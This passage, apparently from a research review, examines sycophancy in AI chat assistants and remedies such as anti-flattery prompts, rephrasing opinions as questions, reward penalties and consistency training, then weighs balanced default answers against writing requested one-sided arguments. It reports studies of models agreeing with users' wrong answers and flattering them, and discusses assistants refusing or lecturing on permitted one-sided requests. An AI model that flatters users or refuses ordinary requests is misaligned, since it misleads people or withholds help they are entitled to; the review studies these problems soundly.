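Shapira and colleagues suspect that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, since people tend to agree with themselves. They haven't tested this, but it would apply to the thumbs-up button in a chat app. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too sycophantic. According to Shapira and colleagues, the company said that training had given too much weight to short-term signals of what users liked. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites documentation of the withdrawal and of a training reward aimed specifically at sycophancy.

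Human ratings may cause less sycophancy than they are blamed for. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. Before a model trains on preferences, it learns to imitate example answers. On three tests of sycophancy, the copies from this imitation stage scored at least 92% as high as the copies that had trained on preferences. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In one model, the biggest rise in agreement with users' opinions (11.7 points) came after preference training, in a stage that rewards answers a computer can check.

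These models are far smaller than the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude. Larger models that had been through preference training also wrote many of the example answers, so human ratings could have had an indirect effect. Still, examples can teach agreement without any rater. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes training a model on maths problems in which the user's suggested answer was always right and the model confirmed it. The model then confirmed wrong answers too.

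Some apparent flattery may just be a tendency to accept claims in the prompt. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models also adopt claims attributed to someone other than the user, and that when the user and an apparently reliable source conflict, models more often side with the source. If the resident writes that a traffic engineer thinks the plan is terrible, a model with no tendency to please her might still adopt that view.

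### Telling the assistant not to flatter

The easiest remedy is to instruct the model not to be sycophantic, but this doesn't work very well. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) gave six models contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether video games make children smarter, and added a remark showing which way the user leaned. They measured how much more often a model said yes when the user leaned towards yes than when the user leaned towards no, on a scale where 0 means equally often and 1 means ten times as often.

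Telling models not to be sycophantic reduced sycophancy somewhat in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, but increased it in Llama 4 Scout. The instruction helped least when the user sounded certain, which is when models were most likely to agree.

Bhalla and Gligorić got better results by showing the models ten worked examples of a short routine. The model states what the user is suggesting, states what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, works out an answer without the user's view, and only then gives its final answer. This is close to the "consider the opposite" instruction that Lord and colleagues gave their students in 1984. With confident users, the user's influence on Opus fell from 1.40 (25 times as often) to 0.02, or almost none.

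The side effect appeared in Claude Haiku 4.5, which already tended to contradict confident users. The routine pushed its score to −0.37, meaning it said yes less than half as often when the user leaned towards yes. The resident's opinion would still sway such an assistant, but in the opposite direction.

The routine suits "am I right?" because the user has supplied an opinion that the assistant can reverse. "What are the harms of it?" doesn't suggest an answer, so the assistant has nothing to reverse. "Write the case against it" doesn't ask for the assistant's judgement, so keeping the user's views out of that judgement doesn't change the response.

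Companies' written rules have the same difficulty. To avoid being paternalistic, OpenAI puts as many of its rules as possible at the weakest level of authority, where context alone can override them. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the default against swearing. Even a much stricter rule against flattery would not stop the assistant from writing the resident's brief, because OpenAI wants it to write one-sided arguments on request.

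### Turning the opinion into a question

In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute looked for the wording that provokes sycophancy and then removed it. They started with 40 debatable questions, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds. They rewrote each as a plain statement, a belief and a firm conviction, in positive and negative versions. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied, and two of those models graded the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

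Replies to questions showed almost no sycophancy. Replies to statements scored about 24 percentage points higher, and the scores rose as the user sounded more certain. The median reply across all conditions scored 1 out of 15, so a minority of very sycophantic replies must account for most of that gap.

The remedy is to have a model rephrase the user's statement as a question before that model or another one answers it. "I believe couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds" becomes "Do couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds?" Dubois and colleagues found that asking for a reply "without being sycophantic" lowered sycophancy by 0.62 on the log-odds scale of their statistical model. Rephrasing within the same reply lowered it by 0.97, and having a separate model rephrase the statement lowered it by 1.68, presumably because the answering model wasn't given the user's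 opinion.

For the resident, this would mean answering "Is the plan a terrible idea?" instead of "I think it's a terrible idea, am I right?" A careless version might leave her message unchanged because it already ends in a question mark. "What are the harms of it?" would stay the same because it is already a proper question. Adding "and benefits" would be a different remedy, because it changes what she asked about.

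Rephrasing could do damage when the resident asks an assistant to "write the case against it." The prompt used by Dubois and colleagues tells the model to turn anything that isn't a question into one, so an assistant that followed it literally would answer "Is there a case against it?" and give the resident an assessment instead of a speech. Dubois and colleagues warn that automatic rephrasing can subtly change what a user meant and may remove reassurance when someone needs it. They tested hobbies, relationships and health but no requests for persuasive writing, and a sensible developer would exempt such requests.

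### Changing what training rewards

If reward models favour agreement, developers could subtract points for it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops preference training from making a model more sycophantic than it was before:

corrected score = original score − λ × agreement, when the user's stated view is false

In the earlier example, where agreement scored one point too high, λ would be 1 and the assistant would still agree with mistakes 30% of the time, because the penalty only prevents an increase. If Yang and colleagues are right that most sycophancy is there before preference training starts, the penalty would leave most of it in place.

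Shapira and colleagues haven't trained a model with this penalty. They also point out that it needs a reliable way to detect agreement, which is hard because people and models often convey a position through which points they include. For example, a reply that lists five harms of the flats and one benefit may never state agreement.

Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, trained models with a changed reward that had separate parts for resisting pressure, sticking to the supplied context, keeping a consistent position, not simply agreeing, and getting the facts right. This reduced sycophancy in all five models they tried, by up to 17 points on one outside test in which the user hints at an answer.

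Correcting the reward model itself has worked less reliably. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports attempts to remove several reward models' internal signal for agreeing with the user. Afterwards, one model favoured users' wrong answers less often on general-knowledge questions (36.2% of the time, down from 50.0%) but more often on maths problems (88.7%, up from 75.6%).

Even a perfect version of Shapira and colleagues' penalty would not cover any of the resident's three requests, because it applies only when the user believes something false, and "it's a terrible idea" is a judgement. A broader penalty on agreement could cover "am I right?", but it might also penalise faithful briefs as agreement, and the assistant could learn to write weak ones. Both neighbours would then get worse help with their speeches, without necessarily learning more about the other side.

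### Teaching the model that the opinion is irrelevant

Developers can also change the examples a model learns from. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) introduced artificial examples in which the right answer didn't depend on the user's opinion. Training on these examples made models less likely to repeat a user's view or accept an obviously wrong sum. It worked best after the researchers removed claims whose truth the model didn't know, since a model can hardly learn to put the truth before the user's opinion if it doesn't know the truth.

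A later method, consistency training, uses the model's own answers as training examples. Developers take the model's answer to a plain question and train it to give the same answer when the user adds a preference for a wrong one. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested this on five Google models with multiple-choice questions in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. The table shows how often each model did not follow a user's wrong suggestion, and its accuracy when the user suggested nothing.

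| Model | Avoided sycophancy, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% → 61.7% | 61.0% → 61.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% → 80.0% | 76.9% → 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% → 74.0% | 65.9% → 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% → 79.5% | 81.4% → 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% → 89.2% | 90.3% → 89.1% |

The strongest model gained least, mainly because it had less sycophancy to lose, and it was the only one whose accuracy fell.

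These tests used only wrong suggestions, so a model could do well by ignoring users altogether. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, found that training two small models reduced the influence of correct hints about as much as that of wrong ones. The effect also depended on where the hint appeared. All the hints in training came before the question, and two of the four methods removed less than a tenth of the influence of wrong hints at the end of the prompt. If the resident pasted in the council's summary and typed her opinion underneath, training like this might have very little effect.

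Training against sycophancy can also make a model less responsive to evidence. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four small models to keep a correct answer when a user objected without giving evidence. This worked in 12 of 16 combinations of model and test. In nine of those 12, the model also got worse, on at least one measure, at correcting a wrong answer when given real evidence. In the worst case, a Llama model gave in to empty objections 33 points less often but accepted good evidence about 50 points less often. Training on both skills at once helped, though in seven of the 16 combinations the two skills still didn't improve together.

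This matters to the resident if she has the council survey that found the car park full every evening. Even before the extra training, all four models were less likely to correct themselves when evidence came as the user's own claim than when the same evidence came as a reference note. An assistant that has learned to keep its position might dismiss the survey, even though it is her best evidence.

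Consistency training needs a neutral version of every prompt. "Is it a terrible idea?" works for "I think it's a terrible idea, am I right?" Removing the leaning from "what are the harms of it?" gives a broader question with a different correct answer. "Write the case against it" has no neutral version because the side is part of the task, and a model that learned to ignore the side would give both neighbours the same essay. Irpan and colleagues worry that models might learn to ignore too much, although they found little sign of it.

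### The facts are still one-sided

Newer models seem less sycophantic. Dubois and colleagues found much less sycophancy in GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 than in GPT-4o. Anthropic reports that sycophancy is "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, with a slight increase in "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. But almost all of these measurements concern the assistant's verdict or its manner. Bhalla and Gligorić allowed a one-word answer, Irpan and colleagues counted multiple-choice answers, and Dubois and colleagues' graders looked for behaviours such as flattery and avoiding disagreement. None of these three studies counted how many of the facts in a reply supported the user.

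This gap is serious because Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts, not validation, made people's attitudes more extreme. An assistant could score much better on these tests and still influence the resident's opinion of the flats about as much as before.

Reducing sycophancy can still help when it also changes which facts the assistant presents. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the less sycophantic assistant gave people more points against their leaning and brought the opposing camps closer. Answering "Is the plan a terrible idea?" instead of "am I right?" could plausibly have a similar effect, since a neutral question invites points on both sides. But the brief contains little flattery to remove, and its facts are one-sided because the resident asked for that.

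A more candid assistant might lead users to request more briefs. Someone who asks "am I right?" and gets a lukewarm answer can then type "write the case against it" and get eight good reasons. No experiment discussed here tested whether people do this, and none of the remedies would prevent it.

### Will people use an assistant that disagrees?

Companies have a commercial reason to go slowly in reducing sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues found that people rated agreeing replies more highly and were more inclined to return to the adviser that gave them. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* cites a similar finding that users rated conversations that risked leaving them with false beliefs, or leading them to act against their own values, above conversations with an ordinary helpful assistant. Yang and colleagues add that developers gain from the extra use while users bear most of the risk. A company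 that judged each update by user ratings could easily repeat the GPT-4o mistake.

Users may penalise candour less than this suggests, since Schwardmann's participants didn't prefer extra sycophancy and those in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* gave lower ratings only to the bluntest chatbot. Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with outright disapproval, so their results may not apply to a friendly assistant that still says what is wrong with an idea. Dubois and colleagues cite research that treats friendliness and sycophancy as separate traits, but that research also found that the two interact in complicated ways to affect trust, so a warm tone may not be enough to make disagreement welcome.

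The resident will probably be more receptive to candour if it is useful to her. People in the selective exposure experiments chose opposing material when they were preparing for a debate, and she similarly has a planning meeting ahead. She might resent an assistant that answers "am I right?" with a lecture on housing supply. But if it writes the brief she asked for and adds that the committee will probably ask about rents, she has a reason to want that information.

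## Do balanced default answers change what people believe?

Adding a line about rents to the resident's brief is a small example of an assistant giving people the other side without waiting for them to ask. Leung and Urminsky tested this broader remedy on a search engine and a chatbot, along with two gentler ones that left the correction to the user.

In one study, 130 people looked up caffeine's health effects using their own search terms, and half of them then searched a second time. If the first results had alerted people that their search terms were one-sided, the second search should have weakened the influence of their earlier beliefs. But beliefs before and after correlated more strongly for people who searched twice (0.73) than for people who searched once (0.58), though the difference may be due to chance.

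Imagining the opposite search worked better. Another 431 people were told to search for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, and some of them first considered how their beliefs might have differed with the opposite search term. The benefits group finished 1.67 points above the risks group on a seven-point scale when people got this question only at the end, but 0.87 points above when they got it beforehand. Brenner and colleagues had similar success asking students about the legal arguments they hadn't read, and an assistant could easily ask the resident such a question.

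### Broader answers

To test the stronger remedy, Leung and Urminsky built their own search engine. When 333 people typed a query about caffeine, the engine secretly showed them results for their own words, for the benefits, for the risks, or for both. People who saw both ended up with views of caffeine between those of the benefits and risks groups. People who saw results for their own words were about as negative as the risks group, so an ordinary search about caffeine probably already leans towards the risks.

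A later experiment with 770 people measured beliefs about how thinking abilities change with age. Broad results raised the average belief from 3.28 to 3.88, where a higher number means a more positive view of ageing. Broadening only some of the results also had some effect. When the engine alternated between results for people's own search terms and results for "caffeine health risks and benefits", the average view of caffeine among 193 people was 4.72, compared with 4.22 for people who got only results for their own terms.

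The chatbot experiment was again about ageing, and each of its 793 participants wrote a question on the topic. Half got an answer from ChatGPT after it was instructed to be as relevant and accurate as possible (the narrow answer), and half got one after it was instructed to be balanced, with pros and cons and several perspectives (the broad answer). Both kinds of answer were about 250 words long. The average belief was 3.40 after the narrow answer and 3.98 after the broad one, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations.

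In all these experiments, people rated the broad answers about as useful and relevant as the narrow ones. A company that made its assistant more balanced might therefore lose little goodwill, at least among users who want to learn something. In a separate survey, 84% of 101 people said they would be interested in a "Search Broadly" button, though people who say this may not use it.

### What a moved average can hide

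Leung and Urminsky take the higher averages as a sign that broad answers help people update their beliefs, but an average can rise even when people's starting views matter as much as before. Suppose the resident rates the flats 2 out of 7 and her neighbour rates them 6. If a balanced answer moves them to 2.6 and 6.6, the average rises by 0.6 and the gap between them stays at 4 points. If it moves them to 3.5 and 5.7, the average also rises by 0.6, but the gap shrinks to 2.2. Only the second pattern would mean that balance had weakened the influence of earlier beliefs, and the averages of 3.40 and 3.98 are consistent with either.

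Only one of their experiments, on caffeine, tested this directly, by having half the participants use a broad search term. The link between earlier and later beliefs was somewhat weaker in that group, but the study used Google and a subject few people care about deeply. The closest evidence on chatbots, from *DeliberationBench* (2026), is less encouraging. The paper compared conversations with six language models to deliberative polls, in which a cross-section of the public studies an issue and discusses it. The conversations changed people's answers by about 1 point on a scale from 0 to 10, in much the same way as the polls had. The polls also brought supporters of the two parties closer together, but the paper found no evidence that the conversations did.

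Balanced answers very probably change what people believe about subjects like caffeine and ageing. It is still unclear whether they bring people who disagree closer together.

### Five ways to answer a one-sided request

Even when "write the case against it" overrides the default, the assistant has some choice about what to put around the brief.

| Design | What the resident gets |
|---|---|
| Comply silently | The brief and nothing else |
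| Label the text | The brief, under a line saying that it covers only one side |
| Add a short counter-case | The brief, plus a few sentences on rents |
| Offer the other side afterwards | The brief, then an offer to write the case for the flats |
| Ask about the purpose | A question about whether she is preparing a speech or making up her mind, then the brief |

No published experiment seems to have compared all five among people who had asked for a brief, so the evidence for each comes from a slightly different situation.

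*Divergent Paths to Depolarization* had people argue against a chatbot in a role-playing game. Those who argued for their own side became less polarized than those who argued for the opposite side, and less polarized than people who wrote an essay without AI. People who had to argue against their own view heard the chatbot defend it eloquently, which seems to have discouraged them from reconsidering. Those who argued for their own view presumably heard the other side. If so, the experiment is evidence against silently complying with requests for one-sided arguments, even though people who argued for their own side became less polarized, because the resident's brief gives her an eloquent defence of her view and no opponent.

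Labelling is the design with the best evidence. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans talk to a chatbot that tried to change their views. Some first read a warning that language models can sound confident, can be prompted to persuade, and may emphasise one side of an issue. One of the two experiments was about denser housing, and its chatbot argued for more building with people who, like the resident, opposed it. Across both experiments, attitudes moved by about 8 points out of 100 without a warning, and the warning cut that change by 48%. It had no significant effect on people's general trust in AI.

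In the second experiment, also telling some people which side the chatbot would take made no detectable difference. The resident already knows the side, so a label could only work by reminding her that the text is selective, as Enke's one-line hint reminded people of the numbers they couldn't see. The wording evidently matters, because *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that telling readers an AI wrote a message did not make it less persuasive.

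A label may also make people discount arguments they ought to consider. Orchinik and Rand's chatbot mostly argued against people's existing views, so the warning mainly kept those views from changing. If the resident requested the case *for* the flats to test her own view, the same label could make her learn less from it. She might ignore the label on the case against the flats because she agrees with the text.

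Labelling a chatbot's manipulative tactics may do less to limit people's certainty than to limit how far their views shift. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an interface that points out these tactics to users. People shifted 3.3 points towards the chatbot's goal with the interface and 15.3 points without it, but their confidence in their beliefs rose by about 11 points either way.

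All of these people saw the warning only once, in an experiment. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) followed 45 frequent users through two weeks of ordinary chatting. A browser extension used another company's model to check each answer and flag problems such as overconfidence, invented facts and flattery. The flags were hidden in the first week and visible in the second. Almost everyone said that the flags had made them more aware of possible harms. But users asked for sources, checked a fact or challenged the chatbot after 10.8% of the visible flags and 8.7% of the hidden ones, and the difference was not significant.

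Users also reported looking for alternative viewpoints *less* often in the second week (2.93 on a five-point scale, down from 3.64). The study had no control group, so the drop could reflect a change in what they were working on. It could also mean they had left the checking to the extension, and one participant felt "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged". Similarly, if an assistant labelled the resident's brief as one-sided, she might assume its unlabelled answer to "what are the harms of it?" was complete.

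Records of real conversations are slightly more encouraging. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), users looking for information were about 7 percentage points more likely to challenge an answer with a disclaimer than one without, and about 2 points more likely to check it. But assistants probably add disclaimers to less reliable answers, which deserve more challenges anyway. Neither study counted how often users asked for the other side, which is different from challenging an answer.

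A short counter-case, such as a few sentences on rents, gives the resident the missing argument itself, which a label can't do, but she has to read it. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) tracked people's gaze and found that they pay most attention to the early part of an answer. They soon reach the end of a short answer and go back over it, but with a long one they spend more of their time near the top. The end of a long brief is therefore a poor place for a counter-case, even though it is the most natural one.

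People seem to use opposing points they notice. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) tested a bot that contributed missing arguments to group discussions. Participants noticed they were seeing more new arguments, and in the first experiment they voiced about 10% more distinct arguments than groups without the bot, which averaged 14.7. The bot still worked when people knew it was an AI. The experiments didn't measure whether people changed their minds, and in a group, other people can pick up a point that one reader would skip.

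A counter-case might backfire with someone as committed as the resident. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) suggests, from an exploratory reading of conversations with 336 participants, that people with extreme views may become more entrenched when a chatbot disagrees with them, while moderates may be easier to convince. Sharma and colleagues' opposing search system hardly made people's questions less one-sided, which is another reason for modest hopes.

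Offering the other side afterwards leaves the brief untouched and lets the resident decline. The timing may also help, because people in the 1981 store-manager experiment who had just read something supportive then leaned slightly towards the other side. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), eight essay writers who had made only arguments against a proposal were then given access to an assistant. They added an average of 2.22 arguments in favour that also appeared in its answers. But writers who were short of time added only 0.68 arguments of any kind at that stage, so someone finishing a speech on the morning of the planning meeting would probably ignore the offer.

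She might ignore the offer even on a quiet evening. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025) notes that people often don't meaningfully inspect the sources that come with AI answers, and an offer also depends on an extra click. The 84% who liked the idea of a "Search Broadly" button were not asked to read anything.

The assistant can ask the resident about her purpose. If she says she is preparing a speech, it can write a wholehearted one and perhaps list the questions the committee will ask. If she says she is still deciding, it can suggest seeing both cases. This is the only design that separates the two purposes, but answering the question might make her less critical of the brief that follows. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people who had answered a chatbot's clarifying questions spent less time reviewing its response than people who were asked none, whether or not the response contained an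 error. Those who were asked none spent about 81 seconds on it. Perhaps people who have explained what they want assume that they got it.

Asking users about their own thinking could work better than asking them about the task. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* describes an experiment in which people researching a subject with AI occasionally got prompts to reflect on how they were thinking. They explored more topics and asked more critical questions than people who didn't get the prompts. This is the best sign that something an assistant adds can change what people ask next, although these people were searching for information and had not asked the AI to argue one side.

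On this evidence, a short counter-case near the top of the answer, or a plain label if there is no room for one, looks more promising than an offer that the user has to accept. A direct comparison could easily show no difference between them.

### When balance misleads

Giving both sides can mislead people when the evidence is lopsided, a problem journalists call false balance. Suppose nine of ten equally good traffic studies find that new flats do not worsen traffic, and each study is right three times in five, as before. A newcomer who starts out 50% confident that the flats would worsen traffic should be only about 4% confident after reading all ten. If the assistant describes one study from each side, she stays at 50%.

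Balance doesn't have to mean equal space. An assistant that says "nine of the ten studies found no effect" covers both sides without misleading anyone, and OpenAI's written default is to give this kind of proportional coverage. But Leung and Urminsky instructed the balanced chatbot in their experiment to cover pros and cons, which is a cruder rule. They measured what people believed about ageing but didn't check whether those beliefs were accurate, so the move from 3.40 to 3.98 could have taken people towards the truth or away from it.

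Leung and Urminsky also warn that on subjects where false claims are common, such as Barack Obama's birthplace, broader results would introduce those claims to people who hadn't searched for them, even while diluting them for people who had. Broader results also aren't useful for simple factual questions, such as when the Eiffel Tower opens, which don't need a second perspective.

Someone also has to decide which views to include. For the flats, "both sides" might mean the street's current residents and the developer, which leaves out the people who would move in, because they can't yet speak as residents. Companies seem to make such decisions differently. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) summarises a Washington Post test in which ChatGPT most often gave left-leaning arguments on controversial questions, whereas Gemini gave arguments from both left and right.

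*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes research in which more than 10,000 Americans rated the slant of answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the answers as left-leaning. When the researchers prompted models to be neutral, people found the answers less biased and of higher quality, and were more willing to use the model. But Andrew Hall, one of the researchers, points out that what users see as neutral may not be correct, and that a neutral stance can subtly favour the status quo.

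These are good reasons for companies to publish how they choose which views to include, and for assistants to say when they have left one out. They are weaker reasons for giving up on balance, because someone also has to choose what to include in a narrow answer.

### When fair answers look hostile

People with strong views may see a fair answer as biased against their side. In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985) showed 144 Stanford students the same 36 minutes of American television news about the 1982 massacre of civilians in two refugee camps in Beirut. The students rated the coverage from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favour), with 5 as fair. Pro-Israeli students gave it 2.9 on average and pro-Arab students gave it 6.7, so each group thought the coverage favoured the other.

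The two groups even disagreed about what they had watched. Pro-Israeli students estimated that 57% of the references to Israel were unfavourable, while pro-Arab students estimated 26%. Vallone and colleagues thought that people who believe the facts overwhelmingly favour one side will find an even split unfair, and that each side also notices or remembers more of what hurts it. For either reason, the resident could read three paragraphs for the flats and three against, and conclude that the assistant favours the developer.

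That suspicion would make the answer less persuasive. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to talk 2,144 Americans out of economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that rent control is beneficial. Some participants first read that ChatGPT had learned from sources favouring the opposing party, and saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with one of that party's politicians. They changed their minds 28% less than participants who saw no message. They also wrote more, argued back more, and were less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again.

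Still, 72% of the effect remained after a message designed to discredit the chatbot. The hostile media effect also has limits. Vallone and colleagues found no general sign of it when they tested articles about the 1980 presidential election after the vote, when few participants still felt strongly. Later researchers found that it could disappear when the same text appeared as a student's essay instead of a newspaper story, perhaps because an essay reaches so few people. It is hard to guess whether an assistant's answer is more like the essay or the newspaper story, because only one person reads it but she knows that millions of others use the same assistant. The newcomer to the street will probably accept a balanced answer as balanced, but the campaigner, whose selective exposure it was meant to reduce, may not.

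### When the user only wanted a draft

If the assistant adds the case for the flats to the resident's speech for the planning meeting, it makes the speech worse, and she has to find and remove the additions before she can use it. Speechwriters, debating students and lawyers would have the same complaint. The finding that people rate broad answers as equally useful doesn't justify these additions, because everyone in those experiments was trying to learn about a subject.

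Putting the extra material outside the draft answers most of this objection. Elangovan and colleagues' extension showed its flags beneath the chatbot's answer without changing the answer's wording, and 37 of the 45 users said the flag they remembered best was at most slightly disruptive. A sentence about rents above the speech would be no more disruptive, but it would also be easy to skip, since users carried on with their task or changed the subject after about two-thirds of the flags they saw.

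## Should people get a one-sided argument whenever they ask?

A note about rents above the resident's speech takes her a few seconds to read, but somebody still has to decide that she ought to see it. In the October 2025 version of its rules for assistants, OpenAI calls forming opinions "a core part of human autonomy and personal identity" and leaves most such decisions to the user. Supporters and opponents of limits on one-sided arguments can both appeal to this principle, because they disagree about what a person needs to form an opinion.

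### The case for writing it

Planning meetings depend on advocacy. A developer brings a consultant to argue for the new flats, and nobody expects the consultant to spend half the time on objections such as parking. If a resident who opposes the flats has an assistant that will only write balanced text, the committee hears a polished case for the flats and a hesitant one against them. A tenant answering a landlord's lawyer has the same problem. Refusing to write one-sided arguments does the most harm to people who can't pay somebody else to write them.

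John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) defends one-sided argument more generally. Mill thought that in most disputes each side holds part of the truth. He argued that as long as the popular view is one-sided, neglected truths need one-sided defenders too, because these are usually the most energetic. He expected the argument to benefit the "calmer and more disinterested bystander", who at the planning meeting is the committee, rather than the partisans.

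Refusing, or adding commentary nobody asked for, also suggests that the user can't be trusted with an argument. Philosophers use the term epistemic paternalism for controlling what people learn, without consulting them, to improve their beliefs. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved answer provides the plan, while the rejected one starts with ethical questions. Cigarettes do far more harm than opposition to a block of flats, so by this standard a lecture to the resident on housing supply would be hard to justify.

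A more serious worry is that rationing would give one company the power to affect thousands of local disputes at once by deciding which arguments deserved a full brief. OpenAI argues that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Refusing both neighbours wouldn't avoid the problem. OpenAI regards a refusal to discuss a polarising subject as an agenda in itself, because it favours the status quo. On the resident's street, a refusal would favour whichever side had already written its arguments.

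This position also suits a company that sells an assistant. Mill held that if people may do something, others may advise them to do it, but he doubted the rule when advisers make a living by promoting what society considers an evil. He argued both sides and didn't settle the question. A company gains nothing in particular from the resident's opposition to the flats. It would be closer to the case Mill doubted if it earned more from users who came back angrier. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to optimise answers for revenue or for time spent that doesn't benefit users.

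Defenders of compliance can add that one-sided text is easy to find elsewhere. That is true of gun control, so refusing would achieve very little. It is much less true of the car park, where the assistant can give the resident arguments she would struggle to find herself. That is good if she needs a speech, but may be bad if she is still deciding what she thinks.

### The case for limits

People may ask for an answer that they wouldn't want on reflection. After a row with her neighbour, the resident may want to hear that she is right, then wish the next morning that somebody had mentioned rents. Her satisfaction with the answer doesn't settle whether she would want it on reflection, since people in several experiments rated answers that agreed with them as better and fairer.

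This argument is easy to misuse, because anyone who wants to override a request can claim to know what the person would want on reflection. One sensible check is whether she would be glad of the change once she saw it. She would probably welcome a warning that the committee will ask about rents, but it is much harder to imagine her welcoming a refusal.

Mill also supports this side. He thought that someone who knows "only his own side of the case" knows little even of that, and should suspend judgement until they can explain why their reasons are better than the other side's. He worried less about open conflict between half-truths than about "the quiet suppression of half" of the truth, and he saw hope whenever people are "forced to listen to both sides". The resident will have to listen to both sides at the planning meeting, but not while she reads her brief alone at home.

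A short caveat wouldn't have satisfied Mill either. He wanted people to hear opposing arguments from those who believe them and "do their very utmost for them", not just from their own teachers, accompanied by rebuttals. Where a truth has no real opponents, he wanted people to imagine some and give them the best arguments a skilful devil's advocate could invent. An assistant is not a sincere opponent, but it makes a very good devil's advocate. Mill's argument therefore supports assistants that argue any side, provided people sometimes ask for the side they reject.

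If forming opinions is central to autonomy, the sources people use to form them matter too. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen warns against expecting people to work everything out alone, because nobody can check most of what they believe. Everyone has to trust others, but even a set of trustworthy sources may leave out something important. Nguyen imagines a Facebook feed made up of intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics. Its reader would hear all about new art in New York but might miss the country's slide into fascism.

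Nguyen treats such gaps as a flaw in the network of sources, not in the person who relies on it. The resident can think carefully about everything she reads and still never come across the argument about rents. She could find it by asking for the case for the flats, but she can't ask about a consideration she has never heard of. On a reasonable reading of autonomy, she should get some sign that the other reasons exist and an easy way to reach them, without being made to read them.

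The arguments so far concern the user's own good, but many individually harmless requests could also add up to a worse public debate. Suppose all 100 people on the street read only the one-sided argument they requested, and each moves 0.16 points away from the middle of a seven-point scale, the shift Rathje and colleagues found with agreeing chatbots. The two camps end up 0.32 points further apart, although nobody has done anything unreasonable. So small a change wouldn't matter on one street for one evening. It could matter if the gap grew with every issue and every year, but nobody has shown that it does.

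This argument avoids the charge of paternalism because it concerns other people. Mill allowed society to restrain people to protect others, but he added that harm to others doesn't always justify interfering. Limiting one-sided arguments on this ground therefore requires evidence that the harm is large, and there is little of it. Only about 4% of the conversations in Zu's collections touched on politics.

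The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is well known for a similar worry about the internet. Nguyen describes his work on polarisation as mostly about narrow flows of information and missing viewpoints. According to an essay on Brewminate, Sunstein's remedy is more public forums, where people will encounter the other side more often. In a private chat with an assistant, nobody else can present the user with an unexpected argument, so an answer that is balanced by default is probably the nearest substitute for a public forum.

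One objection in the same essay is that most people already encounter opposing views regularly, so they can't be lacking exposure. This fits Nyhan and colleagues' finding that most Facebook users saw some content from sources they disagreed with. But they saw it because other people had written and posted it. Someone who reads a one-sided argument written on request won't come across opposing views in it by chance, so the objection is weaker for assistants than for social media.

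### Missing voices and distrusted ones

Nguyen thinks Sunstein and others treat two different problems as one. In an epistemic bubble, people don't hear some relevant voices, perhaps by accident. In an echo chamber, people have learned to distrust everyone outside the group, so they may hear the other side often and dismiss it each time. Urminsky uses "echo chamber" more broadly, to include people choosing whom to listen to. *Modeling the Movement of Beliefs* (2025) notes that researchers define both terms so inconsistently that their findings sometimes can't be compared.

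A brief against the flats can help create what Nguyen calls a bubble, because it omits the argument about rents. But it gives the resident no reason to disbelieve someone who raises that argument. Bubbles burst easily, and a conversation with her neighbour might be enough to burst this one.

If she instead asks the assistant to explain why nobody should believe anything the council publishes, the text could affect her weeks later, when she sees the council's figures on rents and ignores them. Giving her balanced answers after that might not help. Nguyen argues that exposure to outsiders can reinforce an echo chamber, because members who expect outsiders to lie see each disagreement as confirmation. DiGiuseppe and Robison found a mild version of this in an experiment, where ChatGPT had more trouble persuading people who had read that it was biased against their party.

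The case for caution is stronger for requests like that than for arguments over traffic and shade. Still, sources sometimes deserve distrust, and a good brief might mention that the developer paid for the traffic study. Giving a reason to doubt one study is different from giving a reason to ignore everything a source will ever publish, but many requests fall between the two.

### Did the user choose the slant?

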